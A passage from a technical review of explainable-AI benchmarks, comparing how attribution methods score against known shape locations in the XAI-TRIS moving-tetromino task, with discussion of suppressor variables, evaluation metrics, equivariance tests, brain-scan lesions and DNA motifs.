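| 64 by 64 | Smoothed noise | 0.375 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 64 by 64 | Photographs | 0.6 | 92.0% | 99.9% |
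| 8 by 8 | White noise | 0.65 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| 8 by 8 | Smoothed noise | 0.2 | 99.9% | 88.8% |

On the larger images, the convolutional network made almost no mistakes. The fully connected network misclassified about one image in nine in white noise. The best possible detector would almost never be wrong there, so these errors must come from what the network failed to learn, not from the noise. But the fully connected network reached 99.5 percent accuracy in smoothed noise, so the task does not strictly require convolution.

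The comparison at a single value of α understates the difference, because the convolutional network had already reached the maximum there. Clark and colleagues' results over the full range of signal strengths also favour the convolutional network on the larger images.

On the 8 by 8 images, the advantage nearly disappears in white noise and reverses in smoothed noise. The fully connected network also reached 80 percent accuracy at a lower signal strength than the convolutional network did. One likely reason is that the training set has more examples per placement when the images are small. Each shape has only 168 placements in these images, so the 8,000 training images contain about 24 examples of each, compared with about 1.5 for the larger images. A network that has to learn each placement more or less separately can do so much more easily with 24 examples than with one or two. The theorems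 also give reason to expect this result, since the disadvantage of ignoring the layout of the pixels grows with the size of the image.

The smaller convolutional network is also very limited. Each of its four convolutional layers has four filters of 2 by 2 pixels, for a total of 224 weights and biases, compared with about 2,800 in the fully connected network. Clark and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network may have performed worse because it lacked batch normalization, a technique that rescales the responses inside a network during training. They had to leave it out because some explanation methods do not support it. But the network for the larger images also lacked it and still reached 100 percent. That network had larger filters, more of them, and no subsampling, and these differences are more plausible explanations for the smaller network's worse performance.

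Smoothed noise may be particularly demanding for the small filters. At α = 0.2, a pixel of the shape stands out from the background by only about one standard deviation, compared with more than seven in white noise at α = 0.65. But the difference between neighbouring background pixels has a standard deviation of only about 0.23, so a network that subtracts neighbouring pixels can make the shape stand out clearly. The fully connected network can combine any pixels to do this, while the convolutional network has to both subtract pixels and recognise the shape with four small filters per layer, and its pooling layers discard some of the detail. Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require changing the filter size, the number of filters and the stride one at a time.

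The benchmark compares only two convolutional networks with two fully connected ones. Its results support using convolution for large images with many placements, but they do not show that every convolutional network will do better than every fully connected one on moving shapes.

### Vision transformers and built-in symmetry

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which make weaker assumptions about the layout of an image than convolutional networks do. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then combine these lists, with weights that depend on the patches' content.

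Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so it cannot distinguish an image from a version with its patches rearranged. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) explains that standard vision transformers therefore add a learned code for each absolute position. With these codes, a T in one patch produces different numbers from the same T in another.

Shifts smaller than a patch cause a second problem because they change how the grid cuts up the object. Suppose a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels received the RIGID images. A 12 by 8 tetromino can line up with the grid in 256 ways, and it fits inside one patch in only 5 × 9 = 45 of them, or 18 percent. In the rest, the model would have to combine two, three or four pieces of the shape.

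*Alias-Free ViT* presents a vision transformer whose attention layers are equivariant to shifts. One suitable type of attention, cross-covariance attention, compares features by summing their products over all positions. Shifting the image does not change these sums, so the layer's output shifts with its input. The model also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which occur in photographs because real objects do not move in whole pixels. Ordinary non-linear functions can create detail too fine for the pixel grid. This detail appears as false, coarser patterns that change with the object's exact position. The model uses non-linear functions that avoid this effect, which is called aliasing.

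The resulting network was about 99 percent consistent under fractional wrap-around shifts, and its classification accuracy was competitive. It was also considerably more robust than similar models to realistic shifts, in which part of the scene leaves the image, but it required more computation. Consistency measures only whether the prediction stays the same, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 100 percent. The design handles only shifts, so the network still has to learn rotations from the training images.

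With enough data, a model may learn a symmetry well enough that building it in brings little benefit. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using transformers that predict how rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant models needed less data, but ordinary models could close this gap with enough training on randomly transformed copies of the examples. The equivariant models still did better at every compute budget tested. The task involved three-dimensional motion rather than images, so the result is only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

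## What counts as a correct explanation when the location is known

A network can label every moving shape correctly and still have misleading attribution maps. Judging a map requires deciding which pixels it should mark. The program that generates the XAI-TRIS images records where it puts each shape, but researchers still disagree about whether a correct map marks the pixels related to the class or the pixels the model uses.

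### A separate mask for every image

The ground-truth mask, written F⁺ below, contains the pixels that the blurred and moved shape covers, so Clark and colleagues set it separately for each image. A single mask for the whole dataset would be useless, because every pixel belongs to a shape in at least one image and no pixel belongs to a shape in every image.

A tetromino with blocks 4 pixels wide covers 64 pixels. The blur adds a rim, so the mask has roughly 155 pixels, or about 4 percent of the image.

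In the benchmark's tasks with fixed shapes, this mask contains exactly the pixels whose brightness is statistically related to the class across the dataset. In the RIGID task, almost no pixel meets this criterion, so the mask depends on Clark and colleagues' other criterion, association with the class "by construction".

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a general reason why testing features one at a time is not enough. Several features can together carry information that none of them carries alone. For example, if two independent coin flips are each worth +1 or −1, knowing one flip doesn't help predict their product, but the two flips together determine it. Similarly, a network has to compare pixels with one another to tell a moving T from a moving L.

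The mask is still partly a convention. It covers the positions of both shapes in the fixed task but only the visible shape in the RIGID task. A map therefore loses points in the RIGID task if it marks the dark spot under the end of a T's bar, even though that spot also helps to rule out an L once a network has found the bar.

### Association with the class or use by the model

Wilming and colleagues define the set of features that a map may mark from the data alone:

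F⁺_dep = {d : X_d and Y are statistically dependent},

where X_d is the value of feature d and Y is the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the corresponding requirement the statistical association property. A method has this property if a nonzero importance score, beyond what chance would produce, always indicates that the feature is associated with the class. The requirement works in one direction only, so a map may leave out features that are associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

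The alternative standard asks for F⁺_model, the set of features that influence the model's output. For a linear model, these are the features with nonzero weights. Wilming and colleagues did not attempt a precise definition for more complex models. In practice, researchers change some pixels and measure how the output responds. One such measure is the faithfulness correlation, for which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula

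Corr_S( f(x) − f(x without S), Σ_{j∈S} s_j ).

Here S is a random set of n pixels, "without S" means that baseline values replace these pixels, and s_j is the importance score of pixel j. The correlation is high if replacing the pixels with high scores lowers the output most.

The two standards conflict over suppressor variables. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the model x₁ − x₂ uses both channels, but only x₁ is associated with the signal s. A map that marks both channels is correct by the model standard but wrong to include x₂ by the association standard.

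The model standard is most convincing when a person has to deal with one specific model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) consider a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, which depends on the formula the bank uses. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values ignore correlations between features and give credit only to features in the model. Observational values take correlations into account and can also give credit to features that the model never receives. When they replaced as many as ten of the top-ranked features with their average values, one after another, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

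A suppressor in the bank's formula would matter to this applicant too, because changing it would change the score. It would also matter to a developer who wants to know which inputs could be removed from the model. Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI need explanations that are true to the model.

The association standard is most convincing when people use the map to learn about the world or to decide whether to trust a model. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their example, the measured blood glucose is

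G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but a breakfast with C = 100 would fully explain it. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when C is high. Shapley values reflect this, and someone who reads them might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, although the two are unrelated.

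These are observational Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues would call true to the data. A method can therefore account for correlations and still fail the association standard. Martin and Haufe's own method gives C no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the pixels of ordinary photographs.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it is unrelated to the disturbance in x₂, even though x₂ has as large a weight as x₁. Similarly, a hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may be discriminating or may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. A map of what the model uses looks the same in both cases. Tests that remove features don't resolve this, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so x₂ is still rated "important".

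The problem affects most common methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods produce on a simple problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. Most of the methods give the suppressor nonzero importance.

Even without suppressors, a faithful map may not describe the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can match a phenomenon on every input and still have a different internal structure. For example, one network can tell the T from the L by counting diagonal pairs of bright pixels, and another by counting bends of three pixels. Both label every clean T and L correctly, but faithful maps of the two networks can differ.

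Both sides acknowledge that the right standard depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and found that observational Shapley values recovered more of these genes than interventional ones. Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer at once. Limited access to the model can also restrict the choice of standard. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for users who have a model's predictions but cannot query the model, so the method's explanations can only aim to be true to the data.

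The XAI-TRIS mask follows the association standard, so a low score in smoothed noise can come from either a map that misrepresents the network or a network that uses suppressors. The two standards differ much less in white noise, except at the informative dark spots beside a shape.

### Precision, distance and importance mass

Clark and colleagues compare maps with the mask in three ways. Let |s_i| be the absolute importance of pixel i, and let k be the number of pixels in the mask.

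Precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask:

precision = |top_k(|s|) ∩ F⁺| / k.

The second score uses the earth mover's distance (EMD). Think of the map as a pile of earth with a total of 1, and of the mask as a pile with the same total spread evenly over its pixels. The optimal transport cost OT is the smallest amount of work, in mass times distance, that turns one pile into the other. Clark and colleagues divide it by δ_max, the largest distance between two pixels, which is about 89 pixels in a 64 by 64 image:

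EMD score = 1 − OT(|s|, F⁺) / δ_max.

Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of all importance that falls inside the mask:

IMA = Σ_{i∈F⁺} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|.

A perfect map scores 1 on all three measures, but each penalises different mistakes. The table gives approximate scores for an unblurred T in the centre of a 64 by 64 image.

| Map | Precision | EMD score | IMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole T, evenly marked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
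| Only the middle block of the bar | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The whole T, but 12 pixels too far to the side | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Half the importance on the T, half spread over the image | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| The same importance everywhere | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Precision always selects k pixels, so a map that marks only part of the shape scores lower. Faint importance spread over the background doesn't affect the score, however large its total. The EMD score stays high for maps that mark only part of the shape or narrowly miss it. A map that misses the T completely still scores 0.87, because 12 pixels is a short distance in an image of this size. IMA penalises only false-positive attribution, and the penalty is the same one pixel outside the mask as at the other end of the image.

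Clark and colleagues also compared several kinds of map on an 8 by 8 example. A map of the shape's outline scored lowest on EMD, below a map that marked only some of the correct pixels.

A higher score can be better in one paper and worse in another. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports OT/δ_max itself, also under the name EMD, and replaces IMA with the importance mass error, 1 − IMA. Both are errors, so lower values are better. An EMD of 0.1 in that paper corresponds to an EMD of 0.9 in XAI-TRIS.

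### A correct map of part of the shape

The network with two diagonal filters, which counts diagonal pairs of bright pixels and answers T if the total is above 1.5, shows how these scores work on a model whose workings are fully known. A simple attribution method multiplies the slope of this total at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. On clean images, it gives the following maps, in which a dot is a dark pixel with a score of zero:

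```
Map for T      Map for L

1 0 1          0 1 0
. 2 .          1 . .
```

Each bright pixel's score is the number of bright diagonal pairs to which it belongs. (A bright pixel next to a dark one on the diagonal puts the ReLU exactly at its kink, where common software takes the slope to be zero.)

The map marks three of the four pixels of the T and two of the four pixels of the L. All the importance lies inside the mask, so IMA is 1 for both shapes. Precision is only 0.75 for the T and 0.5 for the L if ties are broken against the shape's unmarked pixels. In an 8 by 8 image, the EMD scores are about 0.97 and 0.95.

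The map is right to omit the missing pixels. Darkening the middle of the T's bar leaves the total at 2, so the network still classifies the pattern as a T. If a test darkens one pixel at a time, the total for the T falls by 1, 0, 1 and 2. These drops equal the scores on the map, so the faithfulness correlation is 1. A map that marks all four pixels of the T equally matches the mask best and would get perfect scores on precision, EMD and IMA. But it describes this network less well, with a faithfulness correlation of only 0.81 in an 8 by 8 image.

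These scores use absolute values, so they also ignore whether the marked pixels count for or against the network's classification. The L's two marked pixels raise the total and so count as evidence for a T. The network classifies the image as an L because the total stays below 1.5, and darkening any pixel can only lower it further. A map that marks those two pixels still gets a full score because they are in the right location.

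### What a map would score by chance

These scores are hard to interpret without a reference level. A uniform map has an IMA equal to the mask's share of the image. For a RIGID shape, this is 64/4,096, or about 1.6 percent, before blurring and about 4 percent with the blurred rim. In the fixed task, the mask covers two shapes with larger blocks, which raises the level to 12.5 percent before blurring. Relative to these unblurred levels, an IMA of 0.125 is no better than chance for the fixed shapes but eight times chance for the moving ones.

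The reference level for the EMD score depends on where the T is. A uniform map scores about 0.76 if the T is in the centre but only a little over 0.5 if it is in a corner, because the importance has to be moved further. This may be one reason the EMD scores of simple baseline maps vary much more than their IMA scores in the RIGID task.

Clark and colleagues use four baselines that ignore the model:

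- a map of random values, which on average has the same IMA as a uniform map;
- the image itself, with absolute pixel values as importance scores;
- the Sobel filter, which detects edges from differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels;
- the Laplace filter, which detects edges from how quickly these differences change.

If a method scores higher than random values, its output contains some information about where the shape is. To credit that result to the network, the method must also score higher than the image itself and the edge filters. In white noise at the RIGID signal weight, the image alone has an IMA of roughly 0.2, several times that of a uniform map.

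A simple correction is to divide by the chance level. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) does this for watermarked photographs. It divides the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 indicates no preference for the area. The highest possible value still depends on the size of the area. It is 64 for a mask that covers 1/64 of the image and 8 for one that covers 1/8.

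The area alone doesn't always give the right chance level. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They measured how much of each map's highlighted region fell inside an expert's tracing of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Random maps put through the same procedure gave a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture.

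Measuring the IMA expected by chance matters when maps favour certain places. If a random map treats all pixels alike, its expected IMA is the mask's share of the image. A method that always marks the central 42 by 42 pixels of a RIGID image has a higher average IMA before blurring, about 2.1 percent instead of 1.6, because shapes cover central pixels more often than pixels near the border. It gets this higher score even though its map contains no information about the image. Scoring each map against the masks of other images would measure this advantage.

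Correcting for chance still doesn't show whether the model uses the marked region. Han and Kim found that a transformer's maps overlapped the ventricle 3.55 times as much as chance, and a convolutional network's 4.20 times, or 18 percent more. They then replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, and did the same to a control region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's prediction six times as much as replacing the control region, but the transformer's only twice as much. In 62 percent of cases, the transformer's prediction hardly changed when they replaced either the ventricle or the region that the map had marked.

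The overlap also poorly identified the individual videos in which the prediction depended more on the ventricle. In Han and Kim's test, the area under the curve was 0.52 for the transformer and 0.67 for the convolutional network, where 0.5 is chance.

Tests that replace pixels can mislead. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had traced, the transformer seemed not to use it, because the other 30 frames still contained the information. Blacking out the region would also have created a dark patch that the network might respond to.

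### Moving the shape and checking the map

Another test needs no mask. If a network gives the same answer when an image shifts or turns, its attribution map should shift or turn too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this into a score:

Equiv(e, x) = average over g of cos( e(g·x), g·e(x) ).

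Here e(x) is the map for image x, and g runs over the shifts or rotations. The cosine is 1 if the map of the moved image equals the moved map of the original up to a positive factor. This score also needs a reference level, because two unrelated maps of random values between −1 and 1 have a cosine near 0, but taking the absolute values of both maps raises it to about 0.75.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for an exactly invariant network, gradients and pixel-replacement methods get a perfect score if the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves any reference image unchanged. Random reference values violate the second condition. In experiments with heart recordings and small pictures of clothes, methods that used random values gave inconsistent maps even though the networks were exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts.

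They then replaced the networks' global pooling with a final layer with separate weights for each position. Training on shifted copies made these networks almost invariant again, but the attribution maps became much less equivariant. In another network, built to favour invariance to rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. Clark and colleagues' convolutional network, which probably has no global pooling either, may have the same problem.

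Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, ran a similar check on photographs. They took 500 images from ImageNet, kept those the network classified correctly, and rotated, shifted and scaled them by varying amounts. They also changed brightness and colour, which should not change the map. For each change, they computed the correlation between the map of the altered image and the map they expected from the original.

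The score is the area under this correlation curve divided by the area under the curve for the predicted probability of the correct class. A value of 1 means the explanation is as stable as the prediction. The table shows results for ResNet50, a common convolutional network, trained with many kinds of altered images.

| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
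| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.449 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (one variant) | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.875 |

When an image was rotated or shifted, the network's prediction stayed the same more reliably than any method's map moved with the image. Gradients and gradients multiplied by the image gave the least stable maps. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, were only slightly better. Training with more kinds of altered images did not solve the problem.

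The stability check can expose an unreliable map, but a map that passes may still mark the wrong pixels. Guided backpropagation was the most stable method under rotations and shifts, but it did badly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. They point to earlier work showing that this method partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network. An edge filter and a uniform map also pass the check perfectly under wrap-around shifts and quarter turns.

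Generated images allow a stricter version of this test. Both of these studies moved the whole picture, but a program can draw the same T in a new place and leave the background unchanged. If the high scores on the map remain at the old location, they depended on the background.

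## How explanations scored against known locations

Clark and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on the networks they had trained for the RIGID task. They compared the resulting maps, and those from the four baselines that ignore the network, with the known location of each shape. They left out the linear model, logistic regression, because it had never performed better than chance on the moving shapes. Its maps could have shown only what a model does when it has not learned the task.

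### Methods, networks and images

The 16 methods obtain their scores in five ways:

| How the method scores a pixel | Methods |
|---|---|
| Slope of the output at that pixel, sometimes with changes to the backward pass | Gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, guided Grad-CAM |
| Slopes or unit activations compared with those for reference images | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP |
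| Change in the output when pixels are replaced or shuffled | LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, permutation feature importance |
| Share of the output passed back through the layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition |
| Activation patterns of the network's units | PatternNet, PatternAttribution |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a map from guided backpropagation by a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, so it works only on convolutional networks. Clark and colleagues generally kept each method's default settings. For methods that needed a reference image, they used one with every pixel set to zero, the average brightness of the backgrounds.

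Thirteen methods ran on networks trained with the PyTorch library. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition required equivalent networks trained with another library, Keras. A difference between PatternNet and integrated gradients, for example, may therefore come partly from the networks.

For each background, Clark and colleagues trained five networks of each kind and scored only the test images that the networks classified correctly. This excludes many images in white noise, where the fully connected network averaged 88.9 percent accuracy. If five such networks erred independently, all five would be right on about 56 percent of the images. The selection removes images that the fully connected network misclassified, so any bias probably favours that network's maps.

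Clark and colleagues published the scores as box plots, which show rankings and spread more clearly than they show exact values. Their main measures are the earth mover's distance (EMD) score, which is high when the importance lies near the mask, and importance mass accuracy (IMA), the share of importance inside the mask.

### Better maps from the convolutional network

Maps from the convolutional network scored higher than maps from the fully connected one. In smoothed noise, the gap was larger for IMA than for the EMD score, at least with some methods. The two networks were almost equally accurate there, so someone choosing between them by accuracy could not tell that one gives much worse maps.

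The 8 by 8 images give stronger evidence that a more accurate network does not always get better maps. In smoothed noise, the fully connected network was clearly more accurate on these images, but most methods still produced better maps for the convolutional network.

Clark and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit shapes that shift and rotate. The size of each unit's window may also matter. When a T activates a first-layer unit of the fully connected network, the unit's slope reaches the whole image, including background far from the T. A unit in the last block of the larger convolutional network takes input from at most 17 by 17 pixels, or 7 percent of the image. Units whose windows contain only background may also stay at zero and so contribute no slope. Nobody has tested this explanation on the RIGID networks, but it fits the finding that the gap was larger for IMA, which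 penalises importance anywhere in the background.

The advantage did not extend to every task. The fully connected network's maps did relatively better on two other tasks from Clark and colleagues, which were non-linear and kept the shapes in fixed places. In MULT, the shape changes the contrast of the background instead of adding brightness. In XOR, every image contains both a T and an L, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness.

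### Smoothed backgrounds

Most methods scored lower in smoothed noise than in white noise, and the drop in IMA was largest in the RIGID task. Clark and colleagues attribute this drop to suppressor variables, which here are the background pixels beside a shape.

The RIGID comparison does not isolate this effect because the shapes were also fainter in smoothed noise. If we ignore the blur, a pixel of the shape stood out by about 4.8 standard deviations of the background in smoothed noise, compared with 10.8 in white noise. A fainter shape could lower the score of any method that multiplies a slope by the pixel's brightness, even without suppressors.

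An experiment in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* avoids this problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen kept the signal weight at 0.2 and changed only the mixture of the two kinds of noise:

background = β · (smoothed noise) + (1 − β) · (white noise).

As β rose from 0 to 1, the maps got worse for every method except PatternLocal, the paper's own method, which turns a local linear fit into an activation pattern. Correlated noise can therefore make maps worse even when the signal weight stays the same. However, this experiment used the XOR task, so the shapes did not move. It is still unclear how much of the RIGID drop comes from suppressors and how much from fainter shapes.

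The convolutional network's maps did well on photographs, but in the examples Clark and colleagues show, the fully connected network's maps tended to highlight the background rather than the pattern. Photographs had the highest signal weight of the three backgrounds, 0.6.

### The Laplace filter

In smoothed noise, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all of the attribution methods. Its maps were better than those from every method applied to the fully connected network, and close to the best for the convolutional network. On the 8 by 8 RIGID images, it beat every method on the EMD score for both networks.

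The filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

up + down + left + right − 4 · centre.

Neighbouring pixels in the smoothed background noise are almost equal, so the filter's response there is close to zero, while at the edge of a shape brightness changes within a few pixels and the response is large. With the benchmark's blur and signal weight, the filter's strongest response to a RIGID shape is roughly a hundred times its typical response to the smoothed background.

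In white noise, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are independent, so the filter adds up their noise, and its output has a standard deviation √(4² + 4) ≈ 4.5 times that of a single pixel. Even the strongest response to the blurred shape is then no larger than the typical response to the noise. A method that beats the Laplace filter only in white noise has therefore not achieved much, because the filter is a weak baseline there, though a demanding one in smoothed noise.

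Clark and colleagues advise taking the RIGID results "with a pinch of salt" because the task needed a strong signal, which made the shapes highly conspicuous. Both networks had to use the same signal strength, and the convolutional network was at or near 100 percent accuracy, so it could probably have handled fainter shapes. Objects in real images usually stand out less, so methods that map conspicuous shapes well may not do as well on them. Clark and colleagues mention an alternative design that uses the same signal strength for all tasks and backgrounds.

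### Differences among the methods

No method was best across all tasks. Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Shapley value sampling produced very similar scores in most cases, as one might expect, since all three approximate Shapley values. Permutation feature importance had high IMA scores in many tasks with the convolutional network but low ones with the fully connected network.

LIME often failed to produce meaningful maps of the 64 by 64 images, whichever network it explained, but did better at 8 by 8. If every pixel is its own patch, LIME has to fit 4,096 coefficients for the larger images and only 64 for the smaller ones, so a number of altered copies that is ample for the small images can be far too few for the large ones. The poor result may therefore be due more to the settings than to a general weakness of local linear fits.

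PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored lower when the shapes moved, but they were the best methods in the XOR task, where the image contains both shapes in known places. PatternAttribution also had the highest IMA in the fixed linear task with white noise, for both the linear and the fully connected model.

Most other methods also did better in the MULT task than in the RIGID task, so movement makes attribution harder in general. The activation-pattern methods are more sensitive to movement because they average over many training images.

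### PatternLocal on moving shapes

Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, guided backpropagation and the two edge filters. They varied the signal weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and required each network to reach at least 90 percent accuracy. Their main results are for a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units.

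PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on RIGID images in white noise. In smoothed noise it was still much better than the other attribution methods, but no better than the Sobel and Laplace filters, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the shapes' sharp lines. This agrees with the earlier benchmark, although the networks, settings and range of signal strengths differed.

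The comparison gave PatternLocal some advantages. For each task and signal strength, a search program tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps were closest to the known masks of the validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and plain gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and the edge filters had none.

PatternLocal also had more room for improvement with fully connected networks than it might have had with a convolutional network, because fully connected networks gave the worse RIGID maps in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network in additional tests, but with the 8 by 8 images, where a shape has only 168 placements and similar training images are much easier to find.

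Another test simplified the images before fitting. LIME improved considerably when each image was reduced to a few common patterns, known as a low-rank approximation, and got worse when it used square patches. PatternLocal worked with all of these versions except the low-rank approximation of RIGID images in smoothed noise. This is probably because a few broad patterns can describe a smooth background well, but a small shape that may be anywhere needs many finer ones, so the approximation loses much of the shape.

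### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) created a less artificial test in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. They placed computer-generated lesions at random positions in real brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. The lesions loosely resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots common in scans of older people.

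The classification task depends on the shape of the lesions, and their position reveals nothing about the class. To make the lesions, Oliveira and colleagues blurred random noise, cut it off at a threshold and kept blobs of two kinds. They measured how compact each blob was from its area A and perimeter p:

c = 4πA/p².

A circle has c = 1 and a square has c ≈ 0.79. Blobs with c of at least 0.8 count as regular, and those with c of at most 0.4 count as irregular. A strip nearly six times as long as it is wide has c = 0.4. Each image contains three to five non-overlapping lesions of one kind, so a network can classify the image from a single lesion. A map that marks only that lesion may therefore describe the network correctly.

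Oliveira and colleagues studied networks that had first been trained on another task. Explanation methods applied to the same network varied widely in how well their maps matched the lesions, even for correctly classified scans. The scores also depended strongly on the earlier task and on how many of the network's layers had been trained on it.

Gjølbye and colleagues used these data to test PatternLocal on a convolutional network with over 90 percent accuracy. Each image had 16,384 pixels (128 by 128), and there were only 2,500 training images, so they divided each scan into patches that followed its visible structures and fitted PatternLocal and LIME to the patches. They scored each map twice, once in full and once using only importance values above 0.9 on a scale normalised for that map. The table converts their error measures into the scores used for XAI-TRIS, so higher values are better.

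| Method | EMD score, full map | IMA, full map | EMD score, above 0.9 | IMA, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.834 | 3.1% | 0.898 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.829 | 2.9% | 0.804 | 2.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 10.6% | 0.834 | 46.2% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.897 | 10.3% | 0.829 | 43.1% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.898 | 10.2% | 0.842 | 44.6% |
| Gradient | 0.876 | 6.7% | 0.829 | 19.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.876 | 6.7% | 0.833 | 19.7% |
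| Laplace filter | 0.869 | 4.4% | 0.815 | 0.0% |
| Sobel filter | 0.863 | 5.0% | 0.724 | 0.0% |

On full maps, PatternLocal and LIME did worse than all other methods, including the edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues blame the many patches of moderate importance, which cover a large area and add up. They consider the second scoring more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions.

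In that second scoring, PatternLocal had the best EMD score, but integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP each placed more than twice as large a share of their importance inside the lesions as PatternLocal did. Their shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points, and their few strongest pixels were in the right place only about half the time. PatternLocal's use of patches limited its IMA, because a lesion that fills a fifth of a patch can receive at most a fifth of that patch's importance. On average, PatternLocal marked 2.5 patches per scan and LIME marked 4.5.

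The edge filters did much worse on the brain scans than on tetrominoes in smoothed noise. Almost none of their strongest responses fell on a lesion, because the lesions are diffuse and the scans contain many sharper edges. Their success on the RIGID images therefore depended on having crisp shapes against soft backgrounds. PatternLocal lost its advantage over the gradient methods on full maps and, when scored by IMA, on thresholded maps too.

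### Motifs in DNA sequences

DNA motifs pose a one-dimensional version of the moving-shape problem. They are short, recurring patterns of DNA letters to which proteins that control genes attach, and they can occur at many positions in a sequence. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, inserted known motifs into artificial sequences and examined the networks' filters directly, without attribution maps, to see what they had learned.

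Koo and Eddy's sequences were 200 letters long and contained motifs drawn from a set of 12. The networks' task was to identify which motifs were present. Koo and Eddy varied the filter and pooling-window sizes, then compared the first-layer filters with the planted motifs.

Networks with small pooling windows tended to learn partial motifs, while those with large windows tended to learn whole ones. A layer that pools over two positions preserves almost all the information about the order and spacing of partial matches, so later layers can assemble a motif from its parts. Pooling over 50 positions removes most of that information, so a first-layer filter has to recognise the whole motif by itself, which it can do only if it is at least as long as the motif.

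Both kinds of network can classify sequences well, so accuracy does not show which kind of filter a network has learned. A biologist who reads motifs off the filters of a network with small pooling windows may mistake fragments for complete motifs.

A network with large pooling windows can still learn only parts of a pattern if parts are enough for the task. The two-filter network for the T and the L, for example, pools over the entire image, but its filters detect only two blocks at a time. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on the larger RIGID images could not have learned whole shapes in their first layer anyway, because that layer's filters measure 4 by 4 pixels, the size of a single block, while a complete tetromino measures 12 by 8.

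## Whether a map that lands on the object shows what the network learned

The T is the only conspicuous object in a RIGID image, so even a map that only traces edges, like that of the Laplace filter, highlights it. An attribution map that highlights the T therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned to detect the T.

In the RIGID task, we can conclude without a map that the convolutional network uses the shape in some way, because it classifies almost all new images correctly and only the shape is related to the class. With photographs, however, a network might recognise the object or something else that often appears with it. People use maps to find out which, so it matters whether maps can distinguish the two.

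### How an untrained network can produce a map of edges

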